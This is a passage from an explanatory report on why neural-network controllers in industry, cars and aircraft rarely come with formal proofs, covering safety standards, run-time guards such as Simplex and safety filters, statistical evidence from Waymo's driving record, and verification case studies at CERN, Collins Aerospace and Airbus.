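The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the general part of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The new edition will address AI, mostly by referring to other documents. TR 5469 divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows of adequate methods for class III. The software libraries that run a network can be class I, but the network itself is more likely to be class II or III. BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* shows that the draft covered class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. The draft also allowed integrity levels for hardware that runs any of the three classes. A supplier could therefore sell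 a chip with an integrity level to run a network that has none.

TS 22440 is meant to contain requirements, whereas TR 5469 has only guidance, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. TS 22440 was still in preparation in April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a draft of its third part.

The IEC is open to proofs about software in general. It has published a specification on mathematical and logical techniques for establishing exact properties of programs (IEC, 2024). The new software part of IEC 61508 refers to that specification and clarifies the requirements on formal methods, according to IEC (2026).

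IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, has changed less. The document set that IEC (2026) put on sale in February still contained the 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment. The standard does not consider neural networks for safety functions, so a chemical company that proved a property of such a network would find no rule for how much weight to give the proof.

### Cars and trains

ISO/IEC (2025), a draft on verifying AI systems, lists ISO 26262 for cars and EN 50128 for railway software (replaced by EN 50716 in 2023) among the standards that recommend formal methods for certain safety-critical systems. But the usual formal methods check source code against a specification, so they do not suit a trained network.

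Two newer documents deal more directly with learned components in cars. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough, as when a camera cannot see through fog. It includes guidance on machine learning and on choosing test scenarios. ISO/PAS 8800 is specifically about AI in road vehicles. Fink and colleagues say that both ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469 recommend formal verification for high-risk systems, though the doubts expressed in TR 5469 about verifying a whole AI system make its recommendation rather weak.

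None of these standards stops a company from putting a car on American roads without a formal proof. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator can order a recall if it later finds a defect. California requires a permit for driverless cars but not a formal proof.

### Aircraft

Aviation has an unusually clear rule for using proofs to check conventional software. Under DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main software standard, developers can replace some tests with proofs. But a trained network doesn't fit the main standard, which expects developers to trace requirements down to lines of code.

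SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out the committee's concerns and what a new standard would need. The resulting draft, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, reached public consultation in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That summer, SAE International (2025) was aiming to publish it in June 2026 and EUROCAE by the end of 2026. Either date would have left manufacturers little time to certify anything under the standard by December 2026.

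In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence. It has also studied them with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace.

### Robustness standards and European law

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the standard most directly concerned with proofs about neural networks. It provides a methodology for using formal methods to prove robustness (ISO/IEC, 2023). It does not require anyone to do so, and its preview (ISO/IEC, 2023) presents formal methods as a complement to other methods. It covers only robustness, which on its own is weak evidence that a controller is safe.

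The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have at least partly "self-evolving" behaviour, but it does not prescribe formal verification. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, but also leaves the verification method open. Its high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Cars, trains and aircraft mostly fall outside these duties because the EU regulates them through separate approval laws.

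| Rule | Field | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | General industry | Recommended for some conventional software; the 2010 edition has no method for networks |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions | Possible in part; guidance only |
| IEC 61511 | Process industry | Absent for networks, which it does not consider |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Recommended for some conventional software |
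| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Not required; much of the guidance concerns test scenarios |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Recommended for high-risk systems, according to Fink and colleagues |
| EN 50128, now EN 50716 | Rail | Recommended for some conventional software |
| EASA guidance | Machine learning in aviation | One possible source of evidence |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Machine learning in aviation | Not settled when the draft went to consultation in 2025 |
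| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Robustness of networks | Explained in detail, but not required |
| Machinery Regulation and AI Act | European Union | Not required |

### Who knows how to do it?

Even if a standard required proofs, many companies would have trouble finding people to produce them. Fink and colleagues write that control engineers, process engineers and "even functional safety engineers" are not necessarily familiar with formal methods.

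The workshop behind the report by Farrell and colleagues brought together researchers in formal methods and researchers in robotics and software agents. The roboticists tended not to know what formal methods could do for them, and the formal-methods researchers, in turn, often lacked detailed industrial-scale case studies.

Two passages in the ISO/IEC draft suggest that standards committees also find the subject difficult. The draft first explains soundness as the ability to identify all valid behaviours, which is closer to completeness, and then gives the usual definition. It also suggests, among other options, that users whose solver cannot decide a property strengthen the condition on the inputs. This may well lead to a proof, but one that covers fewer inputs than the engineer wanted. The draft went back to its committee in October 2025, so later versions may correct these points.

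The tools often need expert handling. In VNN-COMP, each tool's developers choose its settings. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV's developers adapted their method to each benchmark in 2025. NeuralSAT's developers advertised that their tool, unlike many others, needed no tuning. An engineer at a chemical plant would not have the developers' help and would probably get worse results than those in the competition tables.

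Licences are a smaller obstacle. Five of the seven tools in 2025 needed one for at least some problems. Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT used the commercial optimisation program Gurobi, CORA and NNV required MATLAB, and PyRAT had its own closed-source licence. The other two, nnenum and SobolBox, could run without a commercial licence, but SobolBox isn't sound. Many control engineers already have MATLAB, though, because Simulink runs on it, and companies that can buy distillation towers can also afford an optimisation program.

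AI agents may reduce the skills shortage. Researchers used Claude Code to help build both Vibecheck and Murray's certifier. An agent that can write a verifier can probably also help choose its settings, although somebody still has to judge whether the requirement is right.

### What research programmes left behind

Governments have funded some of the missing expertise. The best-known example is Assured Autonomy, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA started in the late 2010s to find ways to assure systems that learn.

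The underwater vehicle that Farrell and colleagues describe was one of its case studies. Researchers built it on a low-cost commercial robot and had to deal with currents, poor communications and the lack of GPS. They organised the evidence in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that breaks a claim such as "the vehicle avoids obstacles" into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The proofs about the sonar networks became one part of a larger argument that also included simulations, fault handling and monitoring during missions. A certification body could use such an argument even if no single proof covered the whole vehicle.

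Tools and test problems from the programme have lasted. Vanderbilt University developed NNV partly with DARPA funding, and the tool was still competing in 2026. Boeing's work for the programme produced the aircraft-taxiing problem that researchers still use to test methods for camera-based control. Commercial products that gained approval because of the programme are harder to find. Research grants can pay for a first proof, but a manufacturer needs a reason to pay for a new one every time the network changes.

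### What a company gains from a proof

A company that decides whether to verify a network can compare costs and benefits roughly as follows:

T + ΔL > C

C is the cost of the proof, including any delay. ΔL is the reduction in expected losses from accidents, and T is the cost of other work, such as testing, that the proof makes unnecessary. Under DO-333, T is positive for conventional aircraft software. For a neural network in a chemical plant, T is probably close to zero, because IEC 61511 gives the company no way to substitute a proof for tests.

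Testing can also be enough for moderate targets. If a system passes n independent, realistic tests without a failure, engineers can be about 95% confident that its failure probability is below 3/n. The shutdown system in the earlier example needs a probability below 0.002, which takes about 1,500 tests. At level 4, a safety function that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Showing that by testing would take 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years on one machine. A proof would be much more valuable there, but few companies would give a neural network such a task.

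The incentive to deploy early is strongest for robotaxis. A company that enters a city first can win customers and collect data while its rivals are still testing. Waymo kept expanding in 2026 despite its two recalls. Waymo does not explain in its accounts why it offers no formal proof. Competition may have discouraged one, but that is an inference, and the size of its neural networks may be enough to explain the absence.

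Competition is a weaker explanation for ENEOS, whose long trials suggest that it was willing to spend time on safety. It chose a form of evidence that its operators could understand. It might have added a proof at little extra cost if the standards had given credit for one or if its engineers had been used to producing them.

### Did the rules hold back the tools, or the tools the rules?

Verification researchers can reply that this explanation reverses cause and effect. Regulators cannot sensibly require a proof that no tool can produce, so the rules may be undemanding because the tools are weak.

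TR 5469 states that formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI application because of the size of the executable code. This is direct evidence that its position was based on beliefs about what the tools could do.

The order of events also supports this conclusion. Reluplex appeared in 2017, and ISO/IEC published its standard on proving robustness six years later. By then, robustness was already the property that researchers verified most often. Conventional software followed a similar pattern. Engineers proved properties of the safety software for the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro before it opened in 1998, and the first edition of EN 50128 came out in 2001. Airbus had also replaced some tests with proofs before DO-333 gave the practice a formal basis in 2011.

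However, these precedents show that companies can produce proofs before a general standard requires them, if they or their customers want them enough. The reason given in TR 5469, the size of the code, does not apply to a small controller. By 2026, tools could often handle networks of that size quickly, but IEC 61511 still had no provision for using the results. Standards therefore lag behind the tools for small controllers, although the tools cannot yet do what a useful rule would require for a robotaxi's vision system.

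TS 22440 and the third edition of IEC 61508 could help show how much missing incentives matter. If they let companies use proofs in place of other evidence, and small controllers soon start to come with proofs, missing incentives were probably the main obstacle for those controllers. If companies still don't produce proofs, the shortage of skills or the difficulty of modelling a real plant would be a better explanation.

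## The opposing view: safety need not rest on verifying the network

Many safety engineers think the missing proofs matter less than they seem to, because they need not prove that a controller never makes mistakes if its mistakes cannot hurt anyone. If a simple, separate mechanism can block every dangerous action, the network can have a billion parameters, run on 8-bit arithmetic and change every week without affecting the safety argument. Other engineers rely on a fleet's driving record, which may be better evidence than a proof about an idealised model if the fleet has driven far enough with very few injuries.

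### A trusted backup

Engineers call the use of such a mechanism run-time assurance. Its best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha (2001) explained in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A Simplex system has four parts:

- a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, that nobody has to trust
- a backup controller that is simple enough to verify
- a monitor that checks the state of the plant at regular intervals
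- a switching rule that gives control to the backup while it can still keep the plant safe

The network is in control nearly all the time, so the operator keeps most of the benefit of using it. The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement in F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the network. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an automatic system rolls it upright and pulls it up. Its designers did not need to model how pilots make decisions, just as the designer of a Simplex system does not need to model the network.

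Suppose a network drives a car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup controller brakes at 6 m/s², so the car needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. A monitor that switched to the backup at that distance would often act too late, because it checks only every 0.1 seconds. If the obstacle is 18.8 metres away at one check, the network stays in control until the next and may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At that acceleration, the car covers 1.51 metres and reaches 15.2 m/s, which raises its stopping distance to 19.25 metres. Only 17.3 metres remain, so the car hits the obstacle at about 4.9 m/s.

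The monitor therefore has to allow for one more period under the network's control and switch at 1.51 + 19.25 = 20.8 metres. VerSAILLE uses the same inequality as a control envelope, but proves in advance that the network always satisfies it, whereas a Simplex system enforces it during the drive.

Other delays and errors add to the distance. The next table assumes that the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, during which the car keeps its speed, and that the sensor can overestimate the distance by a metre.

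| What the switching rule allows for | Switching distance |
|---|---|
| Braking from 15 m/s | 18.75 m |
| One more control period at full acceleration | 20.8 m |
| Brake delay and sensor error as well | 24.8 m |
| All of these on a wet road, with braking at 3 m/s² | 44.1 m |

This calculation assumes only one thing about the network, a limit on the acceleration it can command, which one line of code can enforce. But engineers still have three things to prove. The monitor must always be accurate, here to within a metre. The backup must be able to stop the car from every state in which it might take over. And the switch to the backup must happen in time even if the network's software crashes or overloads the computer, so the monitor usually needs its own hardware.

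Such a proof can fail on a wet road. If the monitor switches at 24.8 metres but the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², the car can hit the obstacle at almost 11 m/s. An engineer could use 44.1 metres in all weather, but the car would then brake for many obstacles that it could easily have avoided. A monitor that intervenes too often makes the learned controller pointless, and operators may be tempted to switch the monitor off.

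### Filters and shields

Simplex replaces the network's action completely. A safety filter instead changes it as little as possible. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, build such filters from barrier functions, the same functions h that can prove a loop safe. At each step the filter takes the network's proposed action, u_net, and looks for the action u that solves

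minimise ‖u − u_net‖²
subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh, with u within the limits of the motors or brakes.

If the network's proposal meets the condition, the filter does not change it. For many vehicles and robots, dh/dt is linear in u, so the filter's optimisation problem is a quadratic program, which computers can usually solve within milliseconds.

For the car, an engineer could choose h = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the speed. This is the distance that would be left over if the car braked at 5 m/s². With acceleration a, the rate of change is dh/dt = −v − va/5. If α = 1, the condition becomes

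a ≤ 5(h/v − 1).

Suppose the network asks for an acceleration of 2 m/s² at a speed of 15 m/s.

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 37.5 m | 7.5 m/s² | Accelerates at 2 m/s², as requested |
| 40 m | 17.5 m | 0.8 m/s² | Accelerates at 0.8 m/s² |
| 30 m | 7.5 m | −2.5 m/s² | Brakes gently |
| 22.5 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | Brakes hard |

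The filter's proof depends on the choice of h. The simpler h = d − 5, for "stay five metres away", would not work, because its rate of change is −v, which does not include the acceleration that the filter adjusts. The engineer must also ensure that a permitted action always exists. In the example it does, because the brakes can deliver 6 m/s² and the condition never requires more than 5 m/s² while h is positive. For a plant with many state variables and weak actuators, a suitable h can be very hard to find.

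It is still easier than finding a certificate for a loop that contains a large network, because with a filter, h has to suit only the plant. Fink and colleagues describe certifying a loop with a large network as an active research challenge.

A shield does the same job for controllers that choose among a few actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) developed the idea for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. A program computes in advance which actions are safe in each state, whatever the environment does next, and the shield blocks the others.

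For example, a shield might protect a tank that overflows above level 10. Up to two units of liquid flow in each minute, and a pump can remove two. At level 8, the controller can safely leave the pump off for another minute, but at level 9 the tank could overflow, so the shield turns the pump on. If the pump took a minute to respond, the shield would have to act at level 7. The calculation is exact, but it has to cover every state, and five variables with 100 levels each give 10 billion states.

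Farrell and colleagues describe monitors that could detect faults researchers had deliberately introduced into the debris-grabbing robot arm. They also describe another team's work monitoring the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker in a simulated warehouse. However, a system that detects a violation also needs something safe to do next.

### When the guard needs perception or a safe place to stop

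The braking monitor works only if it receives the distance to the obstacle. In a car, that distance may come from a neural network that interprets camera images. If the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor does not brake and the car may hit the pedestrian, even though the proof about braking is still correct. A monitor that relies on learned perception therefore has the same specification problem as the controller it monitors.

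Engineers can avoid some of this by giving the guard simpler sensors. Lidar measures the distance to a solid object without identifying it, so the guard can brake for anything in the car's path. It will also brake for some harmless things, such as a plastic bag. Distance measurements also cannot show that a lane is closed for construction or that children may be getting off a bus.

Industrial plants are much better suited to guards because a thermometer or level gauge measures the dangerous quantity directly. The interlocks at ENEOS, for example, work without information about how the learned controller chooses its actions.

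The other difficulty is that there may be no safe state to return to. An aircraft in flight cannot be safely switched off, as a heater can. Farrell and colleagues include a case study of drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no GPS and a drone may lose its signal. The backup has to retrace the drone's path and land it, and a collision on the way could, at worst, cause a fire or an explosion. This backup is itself a navigation system and is much harder to verify than a brake.

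Even for a car, stopping is not always safe, since the vehicle behind may not stop in time. Waymo's safety data may reflect this risk. Its cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, where average human drivers would have had about 169, and this 48% reduction is the smallest for any type of injury crash that Waymo lists. But the figures do not show which vehicle was in front or whether the Waymo had braked unnecessarily.

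### How much failure-free testing is enough?

Statistical evidence avoids these design problems because it covers the whole system, including its sensors and any guard. The rule that n tests without a failure support a failure rate below 3/n follows from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the probability that it passes n trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

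Engineers who want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p need this probability to be at most 5%. A worse system would then have been unlikely to produce such a clean record. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives

n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years.

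One death during the test would raise the required distance to about 4.7/p, or 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is below a limit, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

Testing is far less practical for aircraft. Aviation regulators expect a system on a large airliner to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft or 34 years for 10,000 aircraft flying continuously. For targets this strict, engineers have to rely mostly on their understanding of the design.

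This arithmetic treats the car as a black box. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the evidence engineers already had. It points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first.

For example, suppose earlier evidence makes engineers 90% sure that a car's death rate is 0.2 per 100 million miles, and they think the rate is 2 otherwise. A record of 100 million miles without a death has a probability of 82% in the good case and 14% in the bad one. By Bayes' rule, their confidence should rise to

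(0.9 × 0.82)/(0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.14) ≈ 98%.

If they had started at 50%, it would have risen only to 86%. A formal proof could help justify the higher starting point, so on this view proofs and road miles complement each other.

### Waymo's safety record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

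| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 85%.

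This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars, as the company operated them in those cities, injured fewer people per mile than human drivers did. Waymo bases its crash counts on mandatory reports to the regulator, publishes the data and uses peer-reviewed methods. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent analysis by the insurer-funded IIHS, counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. No formal proof about a robotaxi's networks provides comparable evidence.

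The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. The US had 1.10 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). At that rate, about three people would die in the 271.3 million miles Waymo had driven. That is almost the distance the 3/p rule requires, but the rule applies only if there were no deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, so it is not a fair benchmark for city taxis.

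The injury figures also depend on conditions, and they cover only surface streets in five metropolitan areas. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have questioned how much a record from pre-mapped urban roads can show. Those areas get no appreciable snow, but in July Waymo announced that it would soon start driverless operations in Denver, where snow is common. It was also testing its system on a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's advantage over a careful driver might be smaller.

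A low crash rate can also hide repeated violations of a particular rule. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that might pass a school bus with flashing red lights after slowing or stopping. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after mid-November 2025, by which time Waymo said every affected car had received the software fix. In November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the fix had worked.

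Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Such an incident does not appear in injury statistics unless somebody gets hurt. However, once the software has recognised the bus, the requirement is easy to state: the car must stay stopped until the lights go off. Proving that the planning software meets this requirement could have been useful, although NHTSA has not yet established what caused the violations.

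### What happens after an update

Statistical evidence applies to the system that produced it, and Waymo keeps changing its software. Quartz put the record at just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet added about 50 million in the next three months. At that rate, one unchanged version would need around 16 months to reach the 272 million miles that the 3/p rule requires at the 2025 death rate, and few versions are likely to stay in use that long.

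With a fleet five times as large, as Waymo plans, one version could cover the distance in a little over three months, but passengers and everyone else on the road would be subjects in the test.

Waymo combines the miles from different versions because splitting them would leave too little data for each, and notes that researchers studying safety technology often do this. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the service's average effect over several years, but applying the result to a new release assumes that the changes did not make the system much worse. The mailing-list post cites the safety engineer Phil Koopman's point that such assumptions are normally wrong.

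Waymo also tests each candidate release against separate acceptance criteria, and says that the crash comparison is not meant to decide what is "safe enough". Its case for releasing new software therefore depends on evidence gathered before that software drives on public roads, and a formal proof could be part of that evidence.

### Conformal prediction and sampling

Engineers can also apply statistics to the network itself. Conformal prediction, one such method, turns a sample of past errors into a guarantee about the next one.

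Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle, and engineers have 999 images that they did not use in training, each with a known distance. They sort the network's 999 errors from smallest to largest and find that the 990th is 1.8 metres. If the next image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The first 990 places are within 1.8 metres, so the error will be at most 1.8 metres with a probability of at least 99%.

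This works for a network of any size because it only requires running the network. The braking monitor could use the result as its sensor error. But at ten images per second, a 1% failure rate means one error above the limit every ten seconds on average. To reduce the rate to one in a million images, the engineers would need at least 999,999 test images.

The guarantee is also only an average. If one image in a hundred shows fog, the network could fail on every foggy image and the 99% figure would still be correct. And it holds only if future images resemble the test images. Snow can make this assumption false, and the controller can too, because its steering affects what the camera records next.

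Kaulen and colleagues say that NNV's sampling mode for larger networks is based on conformal prediction. Such a tool can draw random inputs from the set it has to check, run the network on them and compute a range that will very probably contain the output for another random input. Because the tool draws the inputs itself, they all come from the same source.

Random sampling can miss the worst input, which may be extremely rare. In one of the aircraft scenarios that Bak and Tran simulated, only about one random encounter in 20 million ended in a near collision. A guarantee that at least 99.9999% of encounters are safe would have been true, even though their directed search found near collisions quickly. Whether this matters depends on how often real aircraft get into such situations, which random sampling from a simulator cannot show.

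### Guaranteed Safe AI and Safeguarded AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the idea of a verified guard to AI systems in general. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that another program can check.

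The verifier can check each action or plan the AI proposes, much as a safety filter does, instead of analysing the AI's network. The AI could also supply the proof for its own plan, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put this into practice. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann recalls that the original plan from early 2024 was to demonstrate the economic value of advanced AI in business- and safety-critical fields. ARIA intended to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. Three parts of the programme would separately develop the language and tools for models and proofs, the machine learning, and the applications, with energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications among the possible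 uses.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns symbols, and that nobody has a model of the physical world detailed enough to support strong guarantees about it. Control engineers face a smaller version of this problem when they estimate the error in a plant model, but the model for a general-purpose AI might have to include people and institutions. The proposal's supporters are aware of the difficulty, including Seshia, who had earlier doubted that anyone could list everything that might appear on a city street. A probabilistic bound can allow for some uncertainty about the model, but somebody still has to justify the probabilities.

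ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit for the machine-learning work, but in late 2025 it moved its effort to the language and tools. It later shifted the main focus of the applications towards cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The mission is still to build a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI, and ARIA expects the first uses to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

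In both fields, engineers often have an exact description of the system, because people wrote the code or designed the circuit. The change fits Dickson's objection, although ARIA may well have had other reasons for it. It also means the programme's first results will probably not show whether a gatekeeper can protect a physical plant, where the model is never exact.

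## Industrial networks that were verified, and what they show

The five explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when engineers try to verify a real industrial network. If computing time is the main obstacle, small networks should already have proofs. If writing the requirements is the main obstacle, proofs should follow wherever engineers know what the network must do. But if standards and incentives matter most, small networks with clear requirements should often remain unverified, even when a tool could check them in seconds.

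Five cases published between 2022 and 2024 allow a rough test. Only one involves a controller. Three involve networks that help plan maintenance, and one involves a network that would detect objects behind a car.

### A cooling-tower controller with 32 neurons

The cooling towers of the Large Hadron Collider take in hot water at the top and air at the bottom. Their controller sets the speed of a fan and chooses between three modes: ventilation, in which the fan blows air through the falling water; showering, in which the fan is off; and bypass. The aim is to keep the outgoing water within strict temperature limits while using as little energy as possible. Model predictive control can do this, but its memory and computing needs are a problem for a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged industrial computer that runs much of CERN's plant.

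*Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to verify a small network that imitates the model predictive controller, using three tools. The network reads three temperatures and has four hidden layers of eight neurons each. PLCverif, which CERN developed, translates a PLC program into a form that a model checker can analyse exhaustively. Z3 is a general-purpose solver for logical and arithmetic formulas, and nnenum is a neural network verifier. The table gives the times in seconds. The first two rows each cover several checks, so their times are averages.

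| Requirement | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some input leads to each mode | 4,932 | 454 | under 1 | Yes |
| Some input leads to each range of fan speeds | 6,162 | 1,741 | under 1 | Yes |
| The fan runs at 60–100% in ventilation mode | 2,469 | 1,049 | not possible | Yes |
| The tower stays in ventilation mode as temperatures rise | 144 | 727 | under 1 | Yes |
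| The mode scores never overflow | 11 | not possible | not possible | No |
| Small input changes do not change the mode | 3,517 | 2,820 | not possible | Yes |

Only some of the counterexamples are faults. In the first two rows, the engineers wanted to find a counterexample. A controller with three modes must switch between them somewhere, so it cannot meet the last requirement everywhere. The faults were that the network broke the fan-speed limit, as a Siemens PLC simulator confirmed, and that it could leave ventilation mode as the temperatures rose.

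The researchers proved only one property, that the mode scores never overflow. This concerns the program's arithmetic, so only PLCverif, which analysed the PLC code itself, could check it. To use nnenum, the researchers had to translate the weights by hand, leave out the final layer and split the network in two, which ruled out checking any requirement that links the mode to the fan speed. They also tried alpha-beta-CROWN but were unsuccessful because of compatibility and reproducibility problems.

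Exhaustive testing was faster than verification for this network. The researchers limited the temperatures to realistic ranges and one decimal place, which left 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 combinations. Testing every one took 288 seconds, while PLCverif's checks took nearly 13 hours in total. But testing would soon become impractical with finer readings. Two decimal places would give about 261 million combinations, which would take about three days to test. The tests also ran in Python, which does not use the same number types as the PLC.

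The published requirements contain several inconsistencies. One assertion treats the fan speed as a percentage and another as a fraction. Ventilation is mode 0 in one place and mode 2 in another. The assertion for the fan-speed limit is missing a "not", so as printed it would fail even for a perfect network. These may be misprints, and the simulator confirmed the fan fault independently. In *Formal verification of critical PLC programs and neural network controllers at CERN*, a talk on the same work, Fernández Adiego also defines monotonicity differently, requiring that the fan not slow down when the temperature rises. If specialists can have this much trouble writing requirements for a network with three inputs, requirements are a real source of error even for small controllers.

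By 2025, CERN had become more pessimistic about model checking. Fink and colleagues judge it unsuitable for networks that are deep or have many inputs, because the parameters create an extremely large number of states, and floating-point calculations take a lot of computation to analyse. Of the six methods they compare, they give it the lowest rating for scalability. This supports the scaling argument for model checkers but not for specialised tools, since nnenum took less than a second on each requirement it could handle.

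The network was a preliminary version that CERN did not intend to put into service. Neither the 2023 study nor the 2025 review reports that a verified successor is running the towers.

### Networks that help plan maintenance

Airlines often replace parts on a fixed schedule, whatever their condition. Collins Aerospace has developed networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a component, such as a bearing, from recent sensor readings. The three networks it contributed to VNN-COMP have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs.

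Kaulen and colleagues describe three kinds of requirement for these networks. Small changes to some readings must not change the estimate much, the estimate must move in the expected direction when certain readings shift, and it must stay within an expected range whenever the inputs are within given ranges. According to Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 competition, alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 62 instances, proving 45 and refuting 17.

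Network size therefore did not prevent verification, although some of the requirements are quite weak. The robustness properties allow between two and 16 inputs to change by 5% to 40%. Even in a network with only 400 inputs, at least 384 readings stay unchanged, whereas every sensor in a real aircraft is slightly noisy. Collins proposed the benchmark as a realistic example for future avionics, so the results do not show that a verified version is in use on aircraft.

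Airbus has a similar aim but starts from the loads on an aircraft. Engineers can calculate the stress in each part with detailed simulations, but these take too much computation to run for every flight of every aircraft. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) tests networks that approximate the simulations. Each network takes 216 load values, has two hidden layers of 165 neurons and predicts 81 stresses.

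Airbus had previously checked such networks by random sampling. The new requirement was that changing each load by up to 5% must not change any predicted stress by more than 5%. For predictions between −10 and 10, the limit was instead a change of 1. The researchers checked 1,000 realistic load cases. They first searched for counterexamples with gradient methods, then tried to prove the remaining cases with bound propagation, and used mixed-integer programming only for those still unresolved.

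| | Network trained for 2 epochs | Network trained for 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by gradient search | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by bound propagation | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by mixed-integer programming | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three stages | 17 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Time with mixed-integer programming alone | 267 seconds | 1,091 seconds |

The tools gave a definite result for every case on an ordinary Apple computer, but the networks failed nearly 45% of the cases. Training for more epochs (passes through the training data) made the networks no more stable and slightly harder to verify.

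The requirement itself may partly explain the failures. Suppose one load adds 100 units of stress to a part and another takes away 80, for a total of 20. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the stress rises by 5 + 4 = 9 units, or 45%. The limit is 1 unit, so even a network that predicted the stress perfectly would fail. The permitted change also drops from 1 unit to about 0.5 just above a prediction of 10. Ducoffe and colleagues found that most counterexamples involved predictions above 10 in absolute value, and they suggest investigating looser limits. The networks were research prototypes, less mature than the models Airbus was developing for actual use.

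It is less clear what went wrong in the elevator case. *Anomaly Recognition with Trustworthy Neural Networks* (Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina, 2024) used data from a simulated Siemens elevator. Each journey between floors gives 187 measurements. One set of networks identifies the type of fault (an ageing pulley, damaged bearings or sliding), and another estimates how far the elevator deviates from normal behaviour. The networks have 48, 96 or 192 hidden neurons.

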